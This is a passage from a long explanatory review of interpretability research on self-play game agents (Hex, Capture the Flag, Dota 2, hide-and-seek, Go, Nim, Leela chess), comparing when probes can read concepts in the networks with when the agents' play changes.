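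To measure progress, Daliri built a set of test positions with the help of MoHex, which can work out which moves win. There were 200 positions for the 6×6 board and 500 for the 8×8 board. Daliri tested a checkpoint after every round of training, using 1,000 simulations per move:

| Best share of winning moves found as black | 6×6, 100 rounds | 8×8, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No forced openings | 85% | 48.4% |
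| One forced move | 96% | 72.8% |
| Two forced moves | 96% | 54.8% |
| Three forced moves | 100% | 72.0% |
| Mixture | 99% | 70.8% |

The forced openings improved results by an average of 10 percentage points on the smaller board and 14 on the larger one. On the 6×6 board, the agent with one forced move reached 96% as black after 27 rounds, while the ordinary agent peaked at 85% one round later and finished at 77%. So the same algorithm and network design can reach a given level of play much earlier if trained on more varied positions.

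However, all four comparisons on each board use the same ordinary agent, so an unlucky run by that agent would make every alternative look good. Daliri also fit no probes and always tested with search. The thesis is therefore evidence about when play improves, but not about whether forced openings would make concepts readable sooner.

### Does the network learn common positions first?

Some positions turn up far more often than others. Neumann and Gros counted positions in the training games of AlphaZero agents for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. The counts followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies:

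frequency of the nth most common position ∝ 1/n^α

The exponent α was between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one, so the network trains far less on the rarer position.

In Connect Four, the errors of the agents' value heads grew steadily as positions became rarer. The most common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by conventional search, so frequency seems to have affected accuracy more than difficulty did.

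The Connect Four comparison uses trained agents and ranks positions by how common they are, so it shows which positions the agents ended up predicting best. Neumann and Gros describe the agents as reducing their errors in descending order of frequency, which suggests that the agents learned the common positions first. That is a reasonable inference, since more practice usually means faster learning, but confirming it would require checkpoints from training.

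Applying an argument about positions to concepts also takes a further step. A bridge can occur in an immense number of positions, most of which the agent will meet once or never. Learning the concept should depend on how often bridges of any kind affect the result, and nobody has compared that frequency with when the Hex concepts emerged.

Neumann and Gros followed one agent through training in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Many Oware games converge on the same few nearly empty boards, so some late positions are as common as openings. The largest agent's predictions for late positions improved throughout training. Its predictions for early positions improved at first, then stalled and eventually got worse.

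They suggest this happened because the correct answers for early positions kept changing. A player with a decisive lead near the end will usually win at any level of skill, so the value head can learn the same answer throughout training. But the value of an opening depends on how well both sides play afterwards, so the network has to keep revising its estimate as the agent improves. If the same holds for concepts, those that decide games within a few moves should settle earlier than equally common ones whose benefits depend on good play later on.

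## What is the order in agents that act without search?

In Capture the Flag, the best-documented case, agents' knowledge about teammates and their own base became readable well before the related behaviour was most common. But the published timelines don't show when both the knowledge and the behaviour began for any one concept, so we can't tell from them which comes first. The main evidence comes from three video-game projects of 2018 and 2019, which are older than the chess and Hex studies and measured concepts less strictly.

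### Play can still run ahead of a probe

In Hex, AlphaZero's play improved before probe accuracy did, probably because search found good moves that the network hadn't yet learned. That can't happen in an agent without search, because every action comes directly from its network.

The training is different too. These agents have no search to imitate, so they learn from the rewards that follow their actions. In simplified form, training adjusts the probability of an action according to its advantage:

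advantage = reward that followed − reward the network expected

A positive advantage makes an action more likely in similar situations and a negative one makes it less likely, regardless of why the action turned out well or badly. For example, an agent might learn to run towards any figure in its team's colour. It would then often escort a teammate carrying a flag, which would look like teamwork to an observer. It could do this even if nothing in its network indicated who had the flag, in which case a probe for "my teammate has the flag" would find nothing.

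So play can't run ahead of the network in these agents, but it can run ahead of a probe for a particular concept.

### How the Capture the Flag agents learned

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) trained agents in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player takes the flag from the opponents' base and carries it home, where the player's own flag must also be in place. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screen and their game points.

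DeepMind trained 30 agents at once, and each game brought together four different ones of similar strength. In plain self-play, all four players would have been copies of one agent. From time to time, an agent that was doing badly against another copied that agent's network and training settings, then tried small changes to the settings. For comparison, DeepMind also trained agents by plain self-play. An agent whose only reward signal was winning or losing learned nothing. One rewarded with Quake's usual points improved but stayed below strong human players, whom the agents from the population clearly beat.

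Each agent in the population also had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. These rewards changed during training, as agents copied the settings of more successful ones. The timeline is harder to interpret because an agent's knowledge could jump when it copied another agent's network, and a change in its rewards could change its behaviour.

### What the agents knew, and when

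Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. Using data from 4.5 million game situations, they used logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict each feature from the network's internal state.

The score for each feature is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen "yes" situation than to a randomly chosen "no" situation. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%. Probes scored 91% at telling whether both flags were lying away from their bases, against 70% for probes of the agent trained by plain self-play with Quake's points. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained network as a control.

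The agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. This order makes sense for an agent that learns from reward, because it has to find the flag to score but doesn't need its teammate's help.

The study gives more exact dates for one feature, whether the teammate is holding the opponents' flag. Probes could read this after 45,000 games, a tenth of the 450,000-game run, when the information was spread across many neurons. A single neuron first carried it at around 200,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a neuron as carrying the information if a single cut-off on its activation gave the right answer more than 97% of the time, over 100 games.

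If the concept counted as learned only once the single neuron encoded it, its date would be more than four times as late. The network had much the same information at both points, but in a different form. A study of individual neurons alone would therefore have missed the concept for more than 150,000 games.

A change in behaviour can itself raise a probe's score for features about the agent's future. For example, whether the agent will soon be in the opponent's base depends on what it does next. An agent that still moves at random can't have a readable plan to enter the base, however well it knows where the base is. As its play becomes more purposeful, its future becomes easier to predict.

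### Comparing the two timelines

To track behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces. They described each piece by facts such as which room the agent was in, how close the other players were and where the flags were. A second neural network compressed these descriptions, and a clustering method sorted them into 32 groups without human labels. The researchers then looked at what the groups had in common and plotted how often three of them occurred during training:

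| Stage of training | Knowledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Own base, then the opponents' base and picking up the flag | Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear |
| 45,000 games | Probes can read whether the teammate has the flag | No separate date |
| Around the middle | A single neuron shows whether the teammate has the flag (about 200,000 games) | Following a teammate becomes very common |
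| Late | Most features are readable | Following has mostly disappeared, and defending the home base is prominent |

The teammate's flag is the closest match between the two columns, because Jaderberg and colleagues describe the behaviour as following a teammate who is carrying the flag. The concept was readable by 45,000 games, and following was most common around the middle of the run. This is consistent with the agent needing the knowledge first. However, the date for the behaviour marks when it was prominent, not when it began, so following might have started to increase before 45,000 games and peaked much later.

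The agent then largely stopped following, although it could still tell who had the flag. Behaviour can therefore disappear while the concept behind it remains. Researchers who compared only the first and last checkpoints would find that the final agent had the knowledge but showed little of the behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that it never learned to act on what it knew.

Home defence shows a longer delay. The agent knew about its own base before anything else, but defending it was most prominent near the end of training. A change in the agent's rewards probably explains much of the delay. The internal rewards initially put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag, but this weight later fell and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the rise in home defence fits the larger penalty, and they describe the behaviour as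 resurging, so it wasn't new. The agent may have known about its base all along and only later had a strong enough reason to stay there.

None of these measurements is a behavioural test like those in Hex. An agent can be near a teammate by accident, and the two-second descriptions don't show whether the agent would have gone elsewhere if someone else had held the flag. The agents' mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training, so the remaining games brought it no closer.

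### OpenAI Five's growing knowledge of Dota 2

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, with a method closer to plain self-play. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes gather gold, fight each other and destroy buildings on the way to a central structure in the enemy base. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the newest version of the network played itself in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG.

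Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, measured two kinds of knowledge during training. For the first, they used the lists of numbers by which the network represents actions and items, known as embeddings. The similarity of two lists a and b is

cosine similarity = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Raiman and colleagues chose pairs of actions that do similar things in the game. These pairs started out no more similar than any others, but were noticeably more similar after about 5,000 steps, and their similarity levelled off at around 30,000 steps. The average similarity of all pairs stayed near 0.03, so the embeddings weren't all becoming more alike.

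These steps are probably versions of the network, since the plot starts at "Version 0". OpenAI published a new version after every 32 weight updates, so 5,000 versions would be 160,000 training steps as counted for AlphaZero.

Similar embeddings are good evidence that the network has learned to treat two actions alike. They are weaker evidence that it has learned a concept, because using two actions in the same situations can be enough to make their embeddings similar. In that case, the measure mostly reflects behaviour.

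### Training a decoder to predict the next attack

For the second kind of knowledge, Raiman and colleagues tried to read future events from the network's memory. They trained decoders to predict when the team would destroy an enemy building and when the enemy would destroy one of the team's. The training target depends on how soon the event happens:

target = γᵀ, with γ = 1 − 1/900

T is the number of time steps until the event. The agent acts about 7.5 times per second, so the target is about 0.78 for a tower that will fall in 30 seconds and 0.61 for one that will fall in 60. The target gets closer to 0 the further away the event is.

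OpenAI trained on slices of only 34 seconds, and most of the interesting events happen after a slice ends. For these events, the decoder's training target is its own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted back to the present. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the slice ends in 20. The correct prediction at the end of the slice is 0.72, which gives a present target of 0.61 after discounting. But if the decoder predicts only 0.40 there, the present target becomes 0.34. The decoder therefore learns to predict distant events gradually, and a low score may mean that it was trained badly, even if the network's memory contains the information.

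Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the run ended at version 56,000. As training went on, the decoders could also detect objectives further ahead. Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

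The team's own objectives would plausibly be readable first, because the network chooses what its heroes do. To predict the enemy's next attack, it has to infer the enemy's intentions from the part of the map it can see.

The claim about planning is less secure because the decoders are non-linear. Each one is a small neural network, so it can combine facts that the agent's network stores separately. If the memory contains the position of each hero, the health of a nearby tower and the number of enemies in sight, a decoder could learn that several healthy heroes beside a weak tower usually destroy it, even if the agent had no plan to do so. Hewitt and Liang's experiments showed that flexible decoders like these especially need a control, but Raiman and colleagues report no decoder trained on the raw game information or on scrambled labels.

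The rising scores show that more useful information became available to the same kind of decoder, but not when or whether the agent's own network combined that information.

### Did OpenAI Five's play change at the same time?

Berner and colleagues used comments from human players to describe how the agent's style changed. Early on, it sought large group fights rather than gathering resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead. If it fell behind, it had no way to recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later, it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still fought in large groups when it was ahead, but learned to avoid fights and gather gold when it was behind.

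The changes in style may be related to the decoder results. An agent that always groups up and attacks may have objectives that are easy to decode, while one that has learned when to avoid a fight may need to know more about the enemy's intentions. This is a guess, because Berner and colleagues don't date the changes in style.

The two timelines also seem to come from different training runs. The original OpenAI Five trained for ten months, during which the developers changed the game version, the network and the available actions more than 20 times. Raiman and colleagues refer to models trained from scratch up to version 56,000, and distinguish them from the model that played OG. These models probably belong to a second run with the final settings. By the end of that run, the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original.

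The skill curve of the original run doesn't help establish the order either. It rises very quickly at first and bends again after about 600 of the run's roughly 770 units of computing power. Berner and colleagues link this bend to a new version of the game and to buyback, an action the agent had just begun to control. Without that information, a reader could easily mistake the bend for a sign that a concept had emerged.

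### Hide-and-seek has clear stages of behaviour

The clearest stages of behaviour in any of the three projects come from OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which Baker and colleagues describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps, which both teams can lock in place. The agents received no reward for using these objects, but went through six stages of strategy, each of which put the other team under pressure to respond:

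| Stage | What the agents do | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps away | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

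The stages are easy to date because the researchers could measure how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how often they locked them. But much of the timing depends on the opponents. Hiders have little reason to lock a ramp until seekers start to use it. Their play would look the same whether they had known for tens of millions of episodes that a ramp lets a seeker over a wall or had learned it only after losing that way many times.

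Instead of probing the network for concepts like these, Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on new tasks, such as keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight. They compared them with agents that had learned in other ways or started from random weights, and repeated the tests with agents from each stage. Faster learning suggests that the network already contained something useful, but that could be better vision or steadier movement rather than a concept of what a box can do. The tests therefore can't show whether hiders represented a ramp as a threat before they began to lock ramps away.

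### Have newer studies tracked both curves?

A brief search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tracks concepts and matching behaviour over training in a self-play agent that acts without search. The closest study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), trained a single agent to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so it helps to plan ahead.

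The agent has no search program, but its network runs three rounds of computation before every move and carries its memory forward. Bush and colleagues probed this memory for two concepts on every square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They also tested behaviour by giving the agent extra time, which should help an agent that plans. They made it stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and counted how many more of 1,000 puzzles it solved.

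Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of a 250-million-move training run. The concepts became readable early in training, and checkpoints with better probe scores also gained more from extra time before acting. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent began to benefit reliably from this time only once the concepts were well enough formed. They describe the concepts and the benefit as developing together, so the study doesn't establish that either came first.

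The Sokoban concepts, like some of the Capture the Flag features, depend on the agent's own future moves. The correct answers change with the agent's behaviour, so the researchers had to fit new probes for each checkpoint, on games played by that checkpoint. Part of the rise in probe scores may come from the agent becoming more consistent, because a checkpoint that moves at random has no settled route for a probe to detect. A concept with a fixed answer, such as whether a box is stuck in a corner, would avoid this problem.

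The extra thinking time works somewhat like additional simulations in AlphaZero. Bush and colleagues found signs that the network searches internally, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at once. AlphaZero's search was part of the program from the first game, but the Sokoban agent had to learn its own, so it couldn't rely on a search that was already ahead of its network.

Results differed in a study of noughts and crosses, but its models had learned from text before they trained on the game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to name the best move in a given position, with rewards based on a complete solution of the game. The trained models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the original models when they were forced to use the same answer format.

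In the model that played best, the internal representations became organised mainly around how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, had only a weak influence throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that training rearranged the information in the network without adding or removing concepts. Their measure shows how strongly a concept shapes the overall pattern of activations, so a probe might still detect a concept that scores low. A model can therefore get much better at choosing moves without strategic concepts becoming correspondingly more prominent, at least if it starts with knowledge from elsewhere. The same result would be more surprising in a self-play agent, which starts with random weights.

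## Can an agent become strong while a concept stays unlearned or unused?

An agent can become very strong even if it has only partly learned a concept, or if its network represents the concept but the concept doesn't determine its moves. ELF OpenGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, never fully mastered ladders, which human beginners learn early. Lovering and colleagues' Hex agent won 92% of its games as black against MoHex, but still put stones on cells that couldn't affect the result.

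A concept may be missing from an agent's play because it is barely readable in the network, because something else decides the move even though the concept is readable, or because the agent handles it well in some positions and badly in others. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both a probe and a behavioural test for the same concept, and most studies have only one. A failed probe isn't enough to show that a concept is unlearned, since the pawn concepts that stayed unreadable in AlphaZero's chess network may be there in a form that a linear probe can't find.

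### Dead and captured cells in Hex

A dead cell in Hex is an empty cell whose colour can't affect who wins. A captured cell is an empty cell that effectively belongs to one player already. In the simplest case, black has captured a pair of empty cells because if white plays in one, black can play in the other and make white's stone useless. Neither player should play in a dead or captured cell without such a threat to answer.

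In the tests by Lovering and colleagues, the agent had to avoid such cells while playing against itself. It improved during training, but the fully trained agent still failed about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected these two concepts less well than the others, especially dead cells.

The agent often took longer than necessary to win the endgame with three bridges, where every move looked almost equally good. The training loss helps explain these wasted moves, since it rewards winning but not winning quickly. Lovering and colleagues also built a board on which black could win immediately or form a bridge and win a turn later. In most of 100 searches, the agent preferred the bridge. MoHex takes the immediate win, but only because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the connection.

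Even when the values differ slightly, search may not pick the faster win. Suppose black has two moves, one that wins now (Q = 1.00) and one that wins later (Q = 0.98), and the raw policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. With c = 1.25 and 64 simulations, the search formula gives these scores:

win now: 1.00 + 4/(1 + n₁)

win later: 0.98 + 6/(1 + n₂)

The two scores are about equal when the immediate win has 28 visits and the slower one has 36, so the agent plays the slower move. The raw policy's training target for that move is 36/64, or 0.56, so training barely discourages it.

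Lovering and colleagues leave open whether the agent fails to recognize good moves or just has no preference among them. The 25% failure rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The test counts both players' moves, and once a game is decided, the winner can waste a move and still win, while the loser can't change the result. A small chance of filling the cell on each move also adds up over a game. If it were 1.4% per move, it would reach about 25% over twenty moves.

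The low probe scores also don't show whether the network only partly learned to recognise dead cells, or learned the concept but doesn't use it. Training puts little pressure on a network to represent a distinction that rarely changes the result. A stricter test would count a filled cell as a mistake only if it turned a won position into a lost one. MoHex could check this, since it plays perfectly on boards of this size.

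### Ladders in Go

Indifference can't explain mistakes with ladders, because a player who misjudges a ladder can lose many stones. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty, and the defender keeps extending it to get a second. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If the defender already has a stone in the path, the group usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a line of weak stones. Otherwise, the attacker captures the group at the edge.

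People find ladders easy because each move forces the next, so they can trace the diagonal by eye. Facebook AI (2019), which built ELF OpenGo, notes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead in this way.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe a training run of 1.5 million steps and about 20 million self-play games. They collected 100 ladder positions and measured how often checkpoints from throughout the run misplayed them. They tested each checkpoint with 1,600 and with 6,400 simulations per move.

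Ladder play improved overall, but unevenly. It tended to improve while the learning rate was constant, worsen after each cut, and then recover. More simulations generally helped, but even with 6,400 the program still made mistakes late in training.

By then it was extremely strong. After about a million steps, it was level with an earlier prototype that had beaten four top professionals 20–0 using about 80,000 simulations per move. By the end of training, it won 60% of its games against that prototype. In the games against professionals, the prototype's estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage.

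The uneven progress may not be specific to ladders, since the program's overall strength also varied a lot between checkpoints. The remaining mistakes are harder to explain this way. Tian and colleagues suspect that this type of network isn't well suited to learning a general rule for ladders and memorises particular situations instead, but they didn't test this.

The limits of search probably contribute too. In the Hex bridge test, the right reply wins at once, so even a small search can find it and give the network a good training target. The result of a ladder may be 30 moves away, and if search misjudges ladders during training, the network is trained on incorrect targets.

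### Can probes find ladders in the same network?

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed a finished ELF OpenGo network for terms that Go players use. They also probed a network that had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. They took positions from 9,524 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for other players, with 458,182 comments in total.

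They labelled the positions in two ways. Simple rules detected whether the board contained a cut, an eye, a ladder or a wall. Separately, they recorded whether the reviewer's comment used any of 30 common Go terms, such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move. They then fitted a linear probe to every layer for each label. The score is the area under the ROC curve, as in Capture the Flag, with 0.50 for guessing:

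| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board (average of four) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Terms in the comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (repeated capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Part of the score for "atari" measures how well ELF OpenGo predicts what a reviewer will write. Reviewers often leave out what both players can see, and they also mention things that never happened in the game. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the network barely represents threats to capture.

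The 0.98 for patterns doesn't show that ELF OpenGo understands ladders either. It is an average over four patterns, and even a perfect score for ladders would only mean that a probe can detect them. Playing well requires determining whether a ladder works, which may depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

The two networks also have very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.97 across the terms, even though the programs differ hugely in playing strength. Readable concepts of this kind are evidently not enough to make an agent strong.

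ELF OpenGo seems to have partly learned ladders, because it handles many correctly and fails on others. Tomlin and colleagues didn't probe the network for whether a ladder works, so it might represent the answer even in positions where the program plays the wrong move.

### Circular groups in Go

KataGo, one of the strongest open Go programs, has a more serious weakness. When a group of its stones closes into a ring, it treats the group as safe until it is too late to prevent its capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo. By getting KataGo to form these rings, the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it wasn't especially good at Go in general. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

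In that study, training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists similar attacks among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs, along with ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders.

KataGo judges the safety of ordinary groups extremely well, so this too looks like a partly learned concept. In training it mostly played copies of itself, which had little reason to build rings. But we can't tell from the games alone whether the network misreads the ring or represents the danger without acting on it. To find out, we would need a probe for the safety of circular groups.

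### The parity rule in Nim

Nim gives researchers something that Go doesn't, a short rule for perfect play. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write each heap in binary and count the 1s in every column:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
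| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A player wants to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here the 8s, 2s and 1s columns are odd, and the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. That leaves 2, or 0010 in binary, which makes all three columns even.

Parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, is unusually hard to learn from examples. Half a chess board still gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning. A network therefore gets little reward for learning part of the rule.

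Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The boards started with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the agents used 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move. These results come from the January 2026 version of the paper:

| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Elo rating during training | Rose quickly | Rose more slowly | Levelled off after about 420 rounds |
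| Raw policy's choice of winning moves | Well above chance | Worse than with five heaps | Close to chance |
| Value head's accuracy | 90% | Over 60% | About 50% |

A value head that always predicted a win for the player to move would also be right 90% of the time, because 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for that player. The raw policy's results are therefore better evidence of what the agents learned than the value head's 90% accuracy.

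Search couldn't always correct the network's errors. In the position shown in the table of binary numbers, the five-heap agent's raw policy gave a probability of 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight counters from the heap of nine. The published visit shares imply that search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. The value head correctly rated the losing move as bad, but it presumably misjudged the position after the winning move. In a six-heap position, by contrast, search favoured the winning move after 65,536 simulations despite a bad raw policy.

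Two control experiments help explain the failure. Zhou and Riis first replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for every position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's figure, so self-play and search could produce useful training targets. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. Under these rules, parity didn't matter and the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds.

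These controls make parity a convincing explanation on the small board, but they don't show that every AlphaZero-style agent would fail. Zhou and Riis used one fairly small type of network and didn't try many alternatives. Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity on boards of every size, but this class excludes many ordinary networks.

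Riis also found that a network trained on examples of correct replies could learn to reply well if it saw the previous position as well as the current one. If all the columns were even before the opponent moved, the network only needs to find which columns the move made odd and make them even again. No one has yet shown that an agent would discover this method through self-play.

Parity in Nim is the best candidate for a concept that stays unlearned, at least with seven heaps, where the agent's outputs were close to chance. Nobody probed the network's activations for parity, though, so we don't know whether it could have been read from them. The agents' strength is also uncertain, because their Elo ratings came only from games against their own earlier versions.

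Zhou and Riis give a simple case in which an agent could win every game without the rule. The board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, so later choices don't affect the result. An agent can memorise the first move and win every time from this starting position, but still choose wrongly in other positions from the same game.

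### A chess network that finds the right move and then rejects it

Leela provides the clearest case of a solution that can be read from a network but doesn't determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) follows chess positions through the 15 layers of one finished Leela network. It doesn't compare training checkpoints, so an "early" solution here is one that appears in an early layer, not early in training.

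The logit lens converts the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the later layers added nothing. This gives a separate raw policy for every layer. In a tournament between these policies, the Elo rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network.

The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. From a larger collection, they selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles in which the network also continued correctly after being given the correct first move.

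The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. But in 97.0%, its value head gave a higher value to the position after the correct move. In 63.4%, the correct move was still the network's first choice just before the last part of the final layer.

A weak middle layer might find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network was looking ahead. They repeated tests from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which examine whether the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Probes predicted the player's next move in the solution with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Disrupting the network's information about that later move also made the correct first move less likely. The network therefore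 did look ahead in forgotten puzzles, and this somewhat influenced its choice of move, but not enough to decide it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. They used Stockfish's terms for king safety and threats to measure which kinds of moves each layer favoured, and found that later layers favoured safer moves. They then changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. The same change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

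This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the change also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so its effect wasn't specific to forgotten solutions. Puzzles reward sacrifices more often than ordinary games do, so making the network more aggressive should help with many of them.

The training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works in most games and applied it where it doesn't. In actual play, Leela can recover the correct move through search, although it needs more simulations than it would with the raw policy from the layer before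 last.

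## Does the arrival of a concept cause the change in play?

No published study appears to have shown that the arrival of a concept causes a self-play agent's play to change. Researchers have edited the activations of finished networks and found that some agents do use the concepts that probes detect. One experiment with AlphaZero also taught an earlier checkpoint concepts from a later one. But evidence that a finished agent uses a concept doesn't show that its play improved because the concept arrived.

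### Why the order of events isn't enough

In chess, many concepts became readable at about the time AlphaZero's opening moves changed. A common cause could explain this. For example, once both sides stop giving pieces away, an unsafe king decides more of the training games. Training on those games could make king safety readable and, separately, teach the raw policy to prefer 1.e4. The opening moves might then have changed even without the king-safety concept.

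Better play can also lead the network to learn the concept. In self-play, an agent's moves determine which positions it trains on. If a Hex agent starts to defend its bridges, for whatever reason, bridges will decide more of its games, and representing them will help the network more.

In Hex, play with search improved before probe accuracy did, so the concept can't have caused that improvement unless the network already had it in a form the probes missed. The concept could still have caused the raw policy's later improvement.

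McGrath and colleagues write that their probes measure only correlation. In the journal version, they add that causal methods would have required them to assume a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, and that this graph might have misrepresented how the network works. Lovering and colleagues likewise say that the order of onsets in Hex doesn't establish cause. They also didn't check whether the agent misplays a concept on the same boards where the network fails to recognise it. That check would need no new training, but finding both errors on the same boards wouldn't prove that one caused the other, since a crowded board could cause both.

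### Changing the position or changing the network

In an intervention, a researcher changes one thing on purpose, keeps everything else as constant as possible and measures the result. To intervene on a chess concept, the researcher can change either the position or the network's activations.

Changing the position rarely changes only one concept. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Suppose a white rook, the black queen and the black king stand on one line, in that order, so the rook can capture the queen. If the researcher moves the queen off the line to remove this threat, the rook gives check. Taking the rook off the board avoids the check but changes the material. In either case, a difference in the network's output could come from this side effect rather than from removing the threat.

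Editing the activations leaves the board alone. A probe's weights w point in a direction along which the activations z vary with the concept, so the researcher can strengthen the concept by adding some multiple a of these weights:

edited z = z + a·w

If the network uses the concept, editing that concept inside the network should change its moves predictably. McGrath and colleagues warn, however, that such an edit may push the network into a state it never normally reaches, making the output of its later layers meaningless. A changed move might then show only that the edit damaged the network. A good experiment therefore includes a random edit of the same size for comparison and a prediction of which move the agent will switch to.

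Even a clean result only shows that the network uses the concept at the checkpoint tested. Suppose a Hex agent first learns to complete bridges from many separate local patterns and later replaces them with a general representation of bridges. Erasing that representation at the end of training would ruin the agent's bridge play, even though the agent was already good at completing bridges before it had the representation.

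### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to an earlier AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether the arrival of a concept during training changes play. They mainly wanted to find chess concepts that people don't yet know and teach them to grandmasters, but first they tested whether another network could learn the concepts.

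They didn't define the concepts in advance. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with clearly worse lines. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as little total weight as possible, that satisfied
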